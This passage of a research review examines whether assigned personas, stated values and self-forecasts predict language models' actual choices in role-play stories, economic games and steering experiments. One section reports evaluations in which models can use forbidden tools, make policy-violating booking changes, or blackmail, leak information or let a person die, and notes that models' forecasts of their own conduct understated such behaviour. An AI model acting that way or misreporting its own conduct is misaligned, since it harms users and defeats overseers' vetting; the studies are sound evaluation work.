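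Higher interview scores also didn't indicate which characters' cards changed a larger share of choices. Across characters, the correlation between the interview score for traits and the share of choices that the card changed was between −0.22 and 0.09. Isolde Varne's card puts her own supremacy above any moral restraint. She affirmed this in every interview and scored 100, but when the card called for force, she backed away, as did the model without the card. The low correlations are less surprising than this example, because most characters scored above 90, which leaves little variation to correlate.

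#### How many choices did the personas change?

"Fewer than one choice in five" is closer to a minimum than to an estimate, because the record of events came from a story in which the character had the card. If the card led the character to start following a stranger, the model without the card is given a record in which the character is already following her, and it may well continue. Zhang and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, the true share lies between the 7% to 18% they measured and the 80% to 86% of choices that fitted the cards. That range is too wide to show that personas matter little.

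The five-step scale can also hide differences. More than half of the time, the card called for pressing on by ordinary means, a single step that covers asking, negotiating and disclosing a secret. A card that turns a polite question into a confession therefore doesn't affect the score, even though it changes the story.

Chance works in the other direction, because the models ran at a temperature of 0.7 and the same prompt could produce a different action on a second try. The researchers assume that the broad steps absorb this variation. Replaying the choices with the card still in place would have shown how often the step changes by chance. The labels are also uncertain, since the three authors checked a sample by hand and agreed only moderately about which step an action belonged to. On the choices that could be compared, the card's effect was 18% using their labels and 25% using the judge's.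 Both figures are high because the sample deliberately included many disagreements between card and default.

GPT-5.5 also played all 40 stories from the beginning without cards, which avoids the problem of the inherited record. These stories scored about half a point lower on a seven-point scale, both for eventfulness and for how close they came to resolving their central conflict. The cards therefore had a limited cumulative effect. Even with them, only seven of the 240 stories ended with a goal achieved, whereas the human authors had resolved the central conflict in 39 of 40. The researchers never replaced the models that ran the story world, so those models may also be part of the reason so few goals were achieved.

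#### Characters that cross the line

When a card conflicted with the default, the character usually followed the card. This happened in 54% to 68% of conflicts in five of the models, and Gemini 3.7 Flash was the only model in which the character followed the default more often. Characters also followed most instructions to use force, threats, theft or deception.

| What the card calls for | Share of choices | Chosen with the card | Chosen without it |
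|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | 4.5% | 67% | 59% |
| Hold | 6.8% | 69% | 66% |
| Press | 52.9% | 86% | 80% |
| Oppose | 18.3% | 85% | 70% |
| Cross a line | 17.5% | 80% | 66% |

The card raised the share of all choices that matched the step it called for from about 74% to 83%. Its effect was largest for open opposition and for crossing a line, where the default is supposed to be most restrictive. When the card called for crossing a line, the models did so 80% of the time, but they also crossed at 66% of these points without the card, so the persona can't account for the whole 80%. By then the plot often led that way, and earlier misdeeds stayed in the record.

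Zhang and colleagues conclude that the persona determines who the character is, while the model limits how far the character will go. When the card called for crossing a line, the action fell short 20% of the time, compared with no more than 3% when it called for yielding, holding or pressing. This comparison is misleading because crossing a line is the top step of the scale, so every miss has to be below it, just as every missed call to yield has to be above it. Models missed calls to yield or hold more often than calls to cross. Better evidence for a cautious default is that the model without the card was too mild for the character at one point in six and too forceful at one in ten. That difference is modest, and it suggests a pull towards the middle of the scale at least as much as a limit on how far the model will go.

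### Restating a trait and acting on it

A simple explanation for much of this evidence is that a personality questionnaire covers almost the same information that the persona has just supplied. *The Personality Illusion* uses "cooperative" as one of its persona adjectives, and its questionnaire, the Big Five Inventory, has an item on whether the respondent likes to cooperate with others. To answer, the model only has to recognise a paraphrase. The moral dilemma doesn't mention cooperation, so the model has to work out whether a cooperative person would change a verdict because a stranger prefers the other one.

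The self-regulation persona offers some support for the idea that self-ratings follow the persona's wording. Its adjectives are close to everyday descriptions of conscientiousness, and self-rated conscientiousness predicted the persona even more clearly than self-rated self-regulation did. The support is weak, though, because the two ratings rise together, so a regression can divide the predictive weight between them almost arbitrarily.

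The other half of the explanation is the model's default. Zhang and colleagues describe a model's choice with a product:

π(*a*) ∝ *q*(*a*) · *w*(*a*)

The probability of an action *a* is proportional to how strongly the persona favours it, *q*, multiplied by how likely the model is to produce it without the persona, *w*. Suppose that a model with no persona is twice as likely to rate its agreeableness 3 as to rate it 5, and gives no other ratings. An agreeable persona that favours the 5 by 50 to 1 raises its probability from 33% to 96%. Now suppose that, without a persona, the same model keeps its verdict on a dilemma nine times out of ten. The persona has little bearing on the dilemma, so it favours giving way by only 2 to 1, which raises the probability of giving way from 10% to 18%. The persona changes both probabilities, but an experiment with noisy scores could easily miss the second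 change.

The product also explains how Isolde could affirm a principle and then not act on it. Describing a ruthless act and carrying it out are different outputs, and training can make a model reluctant to produce one without affecting the other. If the willingness *w* for an action is zero, no persona can make the model take that action.

None of the four studies tests the restatement explanation directly, and it doesn't fit all of their results equally well. Kocielnik and colleagues' character descriptions were not about card strategies or deferring to users, so the models could not simply have paraphrased them when rating their intentions, but the ratings still became steadier. The reflection prompt gives mixed evidence. Removing the question that links the trait to the situation reduced the average improvement from 0.416 to 0.134, which is what we would expect if that inference is the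 difficult part. But a bare reminder of the persona, which makes no such link, still produced an average improvement of 0.330.

The agreeable persona may have changed choices less than ratings because the trait only weakly implies the act, or because the models' default is strong. A persona that names the act, such as "You change your answer when someone disagrees with you", could help tell these explanations apart. If the first is right, it should change choices about as much as "agreeable" changes ratings, and if the second is right, it should have little effect. The questionnaires about strategies come close to this test because they name the act. The one about independent judgement kept models from giving way to users, so their default was not fixed, but the one about deferring did not make them give way more often than usual. It is still open whether text that names the act can make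 a model more compliant, as the agreeable persona was supposed to.

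## Personas and internal steering that do change choices

A persona has a better chance of affecting what a model does in games about sharing money, and in several of them the effect is large. A generous character can hardly keep all the money, whereas an agreeable character could reasonably either keep or change a verdict when someone objects.

In the dictator game, a player receives a sum, often $100, and decides how much to give to someone who has no say. The player earns the most by keeping everything, so researchers treat the gift as a measure of generosity. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In one version, each player serves one year in prison if both cooperate and three if both defect. If only one defects, that player goes free and the other serves five years. Each player does better by defecting, whatever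 the other does, but both do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate. When the game repeats, players can also respond to earlier moves.

### Playing a character in a game

*How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) used a repeated prisoner's dilemma. If both players split, each gets 3 points; if both steal, each gets 1; if only one steals, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Four small open models played 20 Portuguese characters against GPT-4.1 mini, which had no persona. Each session had 15 rounds, and the players exchanged messages before every choice. There were 160 sessions, so each character played only eight, one for each combination of model and temperature.

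Both players split in about 74% of rounds. Characters that the researchers classed as prosocial or principled cooperated most consistently. Two "analytical" characters, a detached reasoner and a risk-taker, had the lowest rate of mutual splitting. They also stole from a cooperating partner more readily than self-interested characters such as a car salesman who always thinks of his own profit. Two characters with eight sessions each are weak evidence for ranking the groups. The partner seldom stole from a player who split, so a character described as retaliating when betrayed had few chances to retaliate.

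In the dictator game, Yeh, Cadigan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpolative Decoding*, varied the strength of a trait. They wrote two opposite personas for each of three traits. The persona for high honesty and humility included "You never take advantage of others for their personal gain." At every step, the model scored each possible next token *t* under both personas, and the software combined the scores:

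*s*(*t*) = *a*(*t*) + λ[*a*(*t*) − *b*(*t*)]

Here *a* and *b* are the scores under the high and low personas, and λ sets the strength. The amount given correlated with λ at 0.74 for honesty and humility, 0.49 for agreeableness and −0.03 for emotionality. The three traits fall in the same order in research on people.

The ranking of these correlations is more informative than their size. In this formula, λ = 0 reproduces the high persona and λ = −1 reproduces the low one, but Yeh and colleagues used values from −30 to 30 in steps of 10. Six of the seven settings therefore exaggerate the difference between the personas, which makes a strong correlation easier to obtain.

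### Large effects that people don't show

An earlier study, *Assessing Social Alignment* (Zakazov, Boronski and colleagues, 2024), found that personas can change choices a great deal without making them resemble human ones. The researchers built each persona from adjectives for one trait, at one of nine strengths from extremely low to extremely high. They first used the ultimatum game, in which one player offers a share of $10 and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. Seven models played the responder, 50 times for each offer and trait strength.

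More agreeable personas accepted more offers, as more agreeable people do. More open personas accepted fewer in all seven models, whereas more open people accept more unfair offers. That human result comes mainly from one doctoral dissertation, so the contradiction is less striking. In every model except GPT-4, some increases in a trait's strength also moved acceptance the wrong way.

The second task was based on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which an experimenter orders a "teacher" to give a "learner" increasingly strong electric shocks. The models continued a story about a teacher with a given personality, 50 times per persona. The table shows the average shock level at which the teacher's part ended. The last column gives the difference, in standard deviations, between the most agreeable teacher and one without a persona.

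| Model | No persona | Least agreeable | Most agreeable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.4 | 33.9 | 5.5 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 33.4 | 35.4 | 24.7 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.6 | 27.1 | 15.4 | 0.7 |

More agreeable people give stronger shocks in this experiment, so the models' results again contradicted the human pattern. But "agreeable" covers both kindness to the learner and compliance with the experimenter, and the models' stories were mostly about kindness. The most agreeable teachers often showed remorse and apologised. Conscientiousness, the other trait in this task, made no significant difference compared with having no persona.

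The models' questionnaire scores changed with the same personas, so self-descriptions and choices changed together for agreeableness. This is evidence against a general dissociation between the two. However, in the Milgram task the model narrates what "The Teacher" does, which is further from its own conduct than a first-person choice.

### A persona that leaves the choice open

Some personas are of little help in predicting the decision that follows. In *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, Won and Hu (2026) told models "You are a native Korean speaker", or the same for one of 11 other languages, and asked for advice in English. They compared this with asking the question in that language and translating the answer back into English. Eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered 600 questions about work, friends, relationships and family. In a separate test,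 the models had to recommend one of three actions.

| Recommended action | Ordinary English | Native-speaker persona | Answer in the language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confront the person | 34.1% | 32.3% | 28.8% |
| Take a less direct route | 52.0% | 53.4% | 57.6% |
| Withdraw | 13.9% | 14.3% | 13.5% |

The persona reduced confrontation by 1.8 percentage points, about a third as much as changing the language did. Both changes were statistically significant, as expected when each of the last two columns is based on tens of thousands of answers. Being a native speaker of Korean doesn't imply any definite way to handle a friend who is late, and the models mostly recommended what they would have recommended without the persona. Averages over 12 languages can also hide changes in opposite directions.

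Won and Hu did not ask real speakers of these languages for their advice, so it is unclear which method comes closer to it. The models were also advising someone else, and their advice may differ from what they would do themselves.

### Removing the words that name an action

Some personas may change a model's choices because the model infers a character from the description and acts as that character would, or because particular words make particular actions more likely. *The Story Shapes the Agent* (Wang, Lester and Srivastava, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on this question. It uses three investigation games with the same rules but different stories: a disease outbreak, a computer fault and a theft in a mansion. In each game, a player can read documents, talk to characters, run tests or move between locations. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B played ten personas in a total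 of 1,890 sessions.

The story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in reading, talking and testing as the persona did. Models talked most in the medical story and read most in the computer one. The games differed slightly in how many documents and characters they contained, which may explain a little of the difference between stories. Personas had substantial effects within a story, but these rarely carried over to another. A classifier trained to recognise the personas from play in one story identified them correctly in a different story 10.4% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

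On average across the models, the persona that carried over best from one story to another was one that "strongly prefers learning through conversation and discussion". The researchers reworded this to "values collaborative epistemic exchange and dialogic sense-making", which removed the words that correspond to an available action. GPT-4o then played 63 sessions with each version. To measure consistency, the researchers correlated the persona's behaviour profile in one story with its profile in another, after adjusting for what was typical of each story. The average correlation fell from 0.22 with the original wording to 0.01 with the new one.

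Wang and colleagues call this a 95% drop, which makes the evidence sound stronger than it is. When they shuffled the persona labels at random, 5% of the results were above 0.33, so the starting value of 0.22 could be due to chance. How often the model talked is more informative. On average, GPT-4o talked 0.64 standard deviations more than was typical of the stories with the original persona and 0.20 more with the rewritten one, so about a third of the effect remained.

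A second rewrite, of a persona that covers every source once, reduced consistency from 0.862 to 0.370. But the same persona had a consistency of about zero with GPT-4o in the main experiment, which is hard to reconcile with a starting value of 0.862, so the second rewrite adds little support.

The first rewrite suggests that the wording itself influenced the model. Both versions describe someone who prefers talking to reading, so a model acting on an inferred character should have behaved much the same under both. But the rewrite also replaced plain English with jargon. Connecting "intersubjective knowledge construction" to questioning a witness takes an extra step, so the original may have worked because its meaning was clearer.

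Other results are evidence against a simple word-matching effect. The number of action words in a persona did not significantly predict how well it carried over, although ten personas make this a weak test. A persona that skims and trusts first impressions was among the most consistent, yet it contains none of the listed action words. When the researchers replaced the names of the actions with codes such as ACTION_BETA, GPT-4o talked even more in the medical story, in 52% of its actions instead of 31%. It could evidently connect a story with an action without a matching verb. Testing the conversation persona with coded actions would show whether it can do this with personas too.

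These results best fit the view that a description changes choices when the model can easily infer an available action from it, whether or not the two share a word. Outright orders require almost no inference. When the researchers ordered GPT-4o to make at least 60% of its actions of one type, that type increased in eight of nine combinations of order and story. The exception was testing in the mansion, which stayed at a little under 20%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the story had already pushed testing to its limit, but the limit more likely comes from the rule that a player can use each test only once per stage.

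### How to make and apply a steering vector

A persona instruction affects a model through the text it processes, whereas a steering vector changes the computation directly. For every token, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which later layers use. Steering adds another list of numbers to them. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, made a vector for altruism in Qwen 2.5 7B in five steps:

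1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 50 dilemmas on subjects such as charity and helping coworkers.
2. Qwen answered each dilemma under five instructions to be altruistic and five to put self-interest first, which produced 500 answers.
3. GPT-4.1 mini rated each answer for altruism from 0 to 100. The researchers kept a pair only if the altruistic answer scored at least 50 and the other scored below 50.
4. They recorded the activations in each layer and averaged them over the tokens of each answer.
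5. They subtracted the activations for the self-interested answer from those for the altruistic one and averaged the differences over all the pairs.

If *P*ᵢ and *N*ᵢ are the activations for the two answers in pair *i*, and there are *n* pairs, the vector is

*x* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ (*P*ᵢ − *N*ᵢ).

Researchers gave the model a game without instructing it to be altruistic. As the model wrote its answer, they added β*x* to the activations in layer 20 of 28, where *x* is the steering vector and β sets its strength.

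Suppose a layer had only two activations, which averaged (3, 1) for the altruistic answers and (1, 2) for the self-interested ones. The steering vector would be the difference, (2, −1). Adding it to the self-interested average at a strength of 1 gives the altruistic average. At a strength of 3, the result is (7, −1), far past the altruistic average. Strong steering can therefore have effects that no ordinary instruction would produce.

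### Steered players

In the dictator game, Qwen gave away an average of $15 out of $100 without steering and $55 with steering at a strength of 3. Steering also raised its offers in the ultimatum game and made it cooperate more often in the prisoner's dilemma. Negative steering had much weaker effects, and beyond −2 it made the model more generous again. At extreme strengths, the model's answers became less coherent and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

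Sun and Zhang also made a vector for expecting altruism from others. It had a larger effect than the original altruism vector on the model's predictions of what another player would give. The original vector therefore probably does more than push the model towards the general subject of generosity.

Ong, Lye and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering*, steered the Big Five traits in Mistral Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model. They compared activations from prompts that assigned 100% and 0% of a trait, found the main direction in which the activations differed, and added that direction to 16 layers at a strength of 3.5. The model then played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas. The table gives median rates.

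| Behaviour | Unsteered | More agreeable |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates with an opponent that always defects | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| Cooperates after a defector returns to cooperation | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Defects in response to a defection | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Makes a different move from the one it announced | 0.70 | 0.00 to 0.10 |

Two players steered towards agreeableness served 60% fewer years in prison between them than two unsteered players. However, players steered towards agreeableness or conscientiousness did worst relative to their opponents.

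One of the two options in this game is the word "cooperate", which is close in meaning to "agreeable". The vector may have made that word more likely without affecting how the model weighs the other player's interests. Giving the moves neutral names would test this. The dictator game avoids the problem because the model has to write an amount.

Ong and colleagues interpret the last row of the table as greater honesty, but a stronger preference for cooperating could produce the same result, because a model that always announces cooperation and always cooperates has no mismatches. Either way, the change benefits an opponent who relies on the announcement.

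### Do the reasons change with the choices?

Under altruism steering, the model's explanations mostly changed along with its choices. In the dictator game, raising the steering strength from −3 to 3 cut the average uses of "utility" per answer from 1.5 to 0.02 and raised those of "kind" from 0 to 1.1. Leon and colleagues also found that talk of friendship tended to go with splitting, and talk of money or vengeance with stealing. The tone of the players' messages was a weaker guide to their choices, since most messages were neutral or happy whatever the players chose.

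Yeh and colleagues found a similar pattern in Pandemic, a board game in which players work together to contain diseases. They blended a prompt that stressed the other player's suggestions with one that stressed tactics. As they gave more weight to the tactics prompt, the model followed its partner's suggestions less often (a correlation of −0.82) and used fewer words about collaboration (−0.65).

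A model's explanation can change along with its choice and still be wrong. In one sample answer, the model that Ong and colleagues steered towards conscientiousness recommended always cooperating as the most beneficial strategy, even against an opponent who always defects. Under the rules it had been given, a player who cooperates against that opponent gets five years in prison per round, instead of the three years for defecting.

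Sun and Zhang also found cases in which the language changed much more than the choice. In a game about compensating someone for an earlier loss, GPT-4.1 mini's altruism ratings tripled between steering strengths of 0 and 5, while the sum offered rose by only half. As the strength of a forgiveness vector increased, the answers received higher ratings for forgiveness, but the choices became less forgiving in several games.

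In one of these games, the player can invest money with a partner who has previously kept everything. The strongly steered model wrote about rebuilding confidence and sent about $30 as a careful first step. Without steering, the model tended to sympathise with the partner's difficulties and write about the possible gains. The vector came from answers about second chances and broken trust. Someone who dwells on broken trust may well invest cautiously, but that link is much less direct than the one between altruism and giving money away.

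The ratings are not independent evidence, because GPT-4.1 mini both gave them and selected the answers that Sun and Zhang used to make the vectors. An answer can score well just by resembling language that GPT-4.1 mini had already classified as altruistic or forgiving. The amounts of money are better evidence of the vectors' effects.

### What separates these results from the null ones

Much of the difference in how strongly personas affect choices comes from how directly they imply the act. Within one study of the dictator game, a persona that never takes advantage of others affected giving more than an agreeable one did, and emotionality had almost no effect. By the same reasoning, we would expect an agreeable persona to have little effect in a dilemma about a patient, and a character's occupation to have little effect in a card game. However, the traits' effects have the same order in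 humans, so the models may also have drawn on more general knowledge of how such people behave.

A model's strong default can override a persona, even one that directly implies a different choice. In the split-or-steal study, phi4 and Ministral 3B split in every round of most sessions, while the two Gemma models varied their play much more with the same 20 characters. A selfish character was unlikely to change how the first two models played, and a generous one could hardly make them split more often. Similarly, Qwen's initial gift of $15 could rise much further than it could fall, which may be one reason why negative steering did so little.

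A persona's measured effect can also depend on which model is tested. GPT-4o showed by far the largest effect in the Milgram story, and in *ActTraitBench* its decisions matched the assigned trait levels about as closely as its self-reports did. A study that used only GPT-4o would probably overestimate how much personas change choices in other models. Zakazov and colleagues also found that the newer of two GPT-4o versions was much more sensitive to the most agreeable persona. Further training can therefore change how strongly a persona affects choices.

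The steering results come from two models, with 7 billion and 12 billion parameters, and the steering changed their activations more than an ordinary instruction probably would. The results show that changing a model's activations can change its choices as well as its language. Researchers have to measure, for each model and task, whether a trait adjective in a prompt changes the same activations enough to affect a choice.

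## Stated values, forecasts of one's own conduct, and reasoning before acting

Stated values are more specific than trait ratings, since a model that says it rejects control over other people should avoid at least some actions. A model's forecast of its own conduct is more specific still, because it names the act. If trait ratings predict behavior poorly only because they are vague, stated values and forecasts should predict it better.

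### From a stated value to a chosen action

Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, tested this for values using a method called ValueActionLens. They took 56 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, including equality, loyalty, wealth and social power. They combined 12 countries with 11 topics, such as work, health and religion, to make 132 settings. For every value in every setting, a language model wrote one action that expresses the value and one that goes against it, which gave 14,784 actions.

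The model under test first states how far it agrees with a value in a given setting. The researchers word this question eight ways, sometimes asking directly and sometimes describing a person who holds the value and asking how much the model resembles them. In a separate task, also with eight wordings, the model chooses between the two actions. The researchers average each set of answers and put both averages on the same scale. The alignment distance is the absolute difference between the two averages.

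In one example, set in an Indian workplace, a model rejected social power but chose the action that begins "I make decisions for my team, delegate tasks effectively". Shen and colleagues count this as a contradiction that could threaten users' autonomy. But any team leader makes decisions and delegates, even one who dislikes dominating people. Raters from the relevant cultures judged 88% of a sample of 90 actions to be correct, so roughly one action in eight may be a poor test of the value it is meant to represent.

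For the alignment rate, the researchers reduce every answer to "agree" or "disagree" and calculate an F1 score:

*F*₁ = 2*B* / (2*B* + *M*)

*B* is the number of cases in which the model rejects a value in both tasks, and *M* is the number of mismatches. The formula leaves out cases in which the model endorses a value both times, which are the large majority. Of the seven models, GPT-4o-mini scored highest, at 0.56, and GPT-3.5 scored lowest, at 0.18. Their mismatch rates were much closer, at 15.5% and 19.2%. If the formula had counted joint endorsements instead of joint rejections, both scores would have been close to 0.9. The researchers acknowledge that the imbalance between endorsements and rejections lowers the scores.

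The mismatch rates also need a baseline, because two sets of mostly favourable answers will often agree by chance. The published figures imply that if the models' choices had been unrelated to their stated values, GPT-4o-mini's answers would have mismatched in about 29% of cases and GPT-3.5's in about 22%. GPT-4o-mini's stated values therefore contained a good deal of information about its choices, and GPT-3.5's very little.

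The models also erred in different directions. In 1,385 of its 1,421 mismatches, GPT-3.5 rejected a value and then chose the action that expressed it. Claude Sonnet 4 did the opposite in 903 of its 1,106 mismatches. A preference for attractive answers might explain why a model endorses a value and then acts against it, but it doesn't easily explain GPT-3.5's pattern.

Shen and colleagues also report lower alignment rates in African and Asian settings for several models. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.67 for the United States and 0.47 for the Philippines. The formula could explain part of this difference, since a model that rejects fewer values in one country will score lower there even with the same number of mismatches. The distances avoid that problem, and they also differed between countries. For GPT-4o-mini, "choosing own goals" had the largest distance of the 56 values in the Philippines but a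 small one in the United States.

### When is a departure from principle inconsistent?

Gu and colleagues compared models' answers to 23 general questions with their choices in concrete cases. Their simpler measure is the size of the difference between the share of a model's general answers that favour a principle and the share of its concrete choices that follow it. This difference averaged 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

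Their other measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two probability distributions:

*D* = *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln[(1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)]

GPT-4.1 averaged 0.70 on this measure and Gemini 0.42, which the researchers interpret as a deeper change in GPT-4.1's internal reasoning. However, both measures are calculated from the same counts of answers, and neither uses data from inside the model. The second gives more weight to departures from near-certainty. A change from 0.5 to 0.9 gives a divergence of 0.37, while an equal change from 0.99 to 0.59 gives 1.22.

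A difference between *p* and *q* isn't necessarily a fault, as Gu and colleagues accept. Someone who thinks people should keep promises can still break a lunch date to take a child to hospital. Departing from a principle is inconsistent only if the circumstance that caused the departure is irrelevant under that principle, including any exceptions its holder would accept.

One of their cases meets this standard fairly well. GPT chose the more attractive partner for a man called Peter, but the higher earner for a woman called Kate whose looks and salary were the same as his. It justified its choice for Kate by her need for compatibility and didn't mention her sex, the only thing that had changed. If sex was a legitimate reason for the different choice, the explanation should have included it.

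A case about bonuses is less convincing. GPT agreed that employees should be paid according to their contribution. Asked why a colleague who had contributed 5% less than others wanted equal bonuses, it chose the motive of maximising his own pay. When "you" had contributed less, it chose the difficulty of measuring performance. The two answers conflict with each other, but neither contradicts the principle about pay, because the question was about motives.

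A model may also have no settled preference to contradict. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave neutral answers to about 84% of the general questions, so Gu and colleagues left it out of their comparison. In *Mind the Gap: How Elicitation Protocols Shape the Stated-Revealed Preference Gap in Language Models*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of allowing neutral answers. They had 24 models compare 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, in pairs, and then choose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas. They used each task to rank the values, then correlated the two rankings.

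When Llama 3.1 405B had to choose one option every time, the correlation was about 0.2. When it could answer "depends" or "equal preference" in the general comparisons, the correlation rose to about 0.7. The correlation also rose for many other models. Much of the apparent gap therefore came from forcing models to rank values when they had no firm preference between them.

But the higher figures are based on less evidence. Sixteen values make 120 pairs, and the models gave neutral answers to 48% to 100% of the general questions. If a model is neutral on 90% of the pairs, only 12 are left to build a ranking from. When the researchers also allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because too few definite choices remained. It seems reasonable to allow "depends" in the general question but not in the dilemma, since an agent in the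 middle of a task usually has to do something.

*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found only a modest correspondence between answers to a 40-item values questionnaire and choices in scenarios, for both people and models, so human consistency isn't a high standard for models to meet.

### Forecasting a character and then playing it

A forecast avoids some of these difficulties because it doesn't require interpreting a principle. Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, had models forecast how various characters would behave in a trust game and then play those characters. The first player receives $10 and sends some of it to a second player, with a larger amount indicating more trust. The money sent triples on the way, and the second player decides how much to return.

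The researchers used 50 characters who differed in age, education, personality and other attributes. In one version of the forecast, the model estimated how much people in each group, such as each age group, would send. The researchers then ranked the groups by these forecasts, and again by the average amounts the model sent when it played the characters. Across nine attributes, the median correlation between the two rankings was 0.83 for Gemma 2 27B, 0.50 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.00 for Llama 3.1 8B.

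These figures are rough. For example, citizenship divides the characters into only two groups, so its correlation must be 1 or −1, and a model that guesses will get a perfect score half the time. The models also overestimated how much personality would matter, with forecasts of the variation explained by openness that were 54 to 56 percentage points too high.

#### Putting beliefs in the prompt

Researchers who simulate people often want to specify how a population behaves. They might want older people to be more generous, regardless of how the model would play them by default. Mannekote and colleagues tested whether the model would follow such specifications by adding beliefs about the groups to the role-playing prompt. They used the model's own forecasts, a slightly altered version that correlated 0.80 with them, and a heavily altered version that correlated 0.20. The table gives the correlation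 between the beliefs in the prompt and the amounts sent. The first row compares the amounts with the model's own forecasts when these were not in the prompt.

| Beliefs in the prompt | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| The model's own | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Slightly altered | 0.08 | 0.30 | −0.14 |
| Heavily altered | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

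Seeing their own forecasts made the two Llama models act more consistently with them, but made Gemma act less consistently. The researchers conclude that imposed beliefs undermine consistency. But the last two rows, unlike the first, compare behaviour with the altered beliefs. Llama 3.1 70B's behaviour correlated 0.50 with its own forecasts. If the model had ignored the added text completely, its behaviour should have correlated about 0.40 (0.50 × 0.80) with the slightly altered version and about 0.10 with the heavily altered version. The measured values of 0.30 and 0.20 are close to these, so the imposed beliefs may have failed to change this model's behaviour rather than disrupted it.

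Llama 3.1 8B's results are harder to explain. It followed its own forecasts perfectly but tended slightly to do the opposite of a nearly identical version of them. With so few groups per attribute, some of this could be chance. Either way, a researcher can't rely on this kind of instruction to control a simulation.

Mahajan and colleagues had no more success when they put each model's own ranking of the 16 values in the system prompt before the dilemmas. A few small models then followed their rankings somewhat more closely, but many models, including all the Claude models, followed them less closely.

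#### Forecasts over several rounds

In a repeated version of the trust game, each model forecast how much one particular character would send per round. Each partner returned a fixed amount every round ($1, $3 or $5, or everything available if that was less), and the forecasting prompt described this rule. The errors still tended to grow as the forecast extended from one round to six, except for Llama 3.1 8B with the two more generous partners, where they stayed level or fell slightly. Uncertainty about the partner can't explain the growth, so the models were failing to anticipate their own play. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may forecast better.

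### Forecasts tested with tools

Blandfort and Pawar included tasks in which a model has tools and can misuse them. They tested nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning. In one task, the model works as an airline's booking agent under a policy of about 1,300 words. A simulated customer demands a change that the policy forbids and keeps pushing. The booking software doesn't block the change, so the model can make it with a tool call. They ran each situation eight times and counted how often the model made the forbidden change and how often it transferred the customer to a human.

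In PropensityBench, another of the tests, the model can use a safe tool or a forbidden one that works equally well, while the pressure to use the forbidden one increases. A set of agentic misalignment scenarios gives a model the chance to blackmail someone, leak information or let a person die when its goal or continued operation is under threat.

The models made their forecasts separately from the tasks. The table gives the average within-model correlation between forecast and measured rates across situations.

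| Behaviour | Forecast from a description | Forecast from the task materials | Same materials, asked about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a forbidden tool | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| Making a forbidden booking change | 0.01 | 0.11 | −0.09 |
| Transferring the customer to a human | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Blackmail, leaking or letting someone die | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.27 |

In the tests with forbidden tools, models could tell quite well which situations would tempt an AI agent, but their answers about themselves hardly reflected this. They mostly said they would not use the tool. When they were given only a description, their forecasts were too low by an average of 42 percentage points.

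Self-knowledge could help far more on the airline tasks, where Blandfort and Pawar estimate that up to 97% of the reliable variation in behaviour is specific to one model. General knowledge of AI agents is therefore of little use for predicting that behaviour, but the models' own forecasts were barely better. This is a weak test of self-knowledge, because each correlation uses only seven situations and has a standard error of about 0.5 before averaging. Even with the task materials, the model also sees only the start of an exchange that can run to 40 steps.

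A forecast of "never" is sometimes true. GPT-5.5 didn't use the forbidden tool in any of the test situations, and neither did Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning switched on. The researchers had to leave these constant results out of the correlations. A forecast of 0% doesn't help someone vetting models tell a safe model from an unsafe one, because both can make it.

Small trials did not reliably predict behaviour. The researchers measured behaviour on similar scenarios written by another model, and the results correlated 0.56 with behaviour in the misalignment scenarios but only 0.14 on average across all nine evaluations.

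### Does reasoning first close the gap?

In *ActTraitBench*, a prompt that made models reflect on their traits narrowed the gap between their self-reports and their decisions. It is less clear that ordinary reasoning helps. Blandfort and Pawar found that a small amount of reasoning left models' forecasts of their own behaviour largely unchanged when they were given only a description. When they were given the task materials, reasoning improved the forecasts of two of the three models, but it also improved forecasts about AI agents in general. Reasoning also changed some of the behaviour, so a forecast made without reasoning may not match what a model does when it reasons before acting.

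Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, argue that reasoning can make matters worse. Their method, VALDI, uses 4,941 scenarios in which someone asks for advice on a personal, social or ethical problem. The researchers rewrote the scenarios to remove explicit mentions of values. Each model does three tasks:

1. It rates whether advice in this scenario should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of ten broad Schwartz values, such as security, achievement and benevolence.
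2. It answers the user immediately.
3. It writes out four steps of reasoning and then answers the user.

A pair of GPT-4.1 models then identifies the values in each answer and labels each one as encouraged, discouraged or neutral. A value that doesn't appear counts as neutral. The alignment rate is an F1 score calculated separately for each of the three labels and then averaged, which avoids the one-sidedness of the ValueActionLens score. The alignment distance codes the labels as 1, −1 and 0:

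distance = (1/20) Σₖ |*v*ₖ − *a*ₖ|

where *v*ₖ is the stated position on value *k* and *a*ₖ is the position in the answer. The largest possible total over ten values is 20, so the distance runs from 0 to 1.

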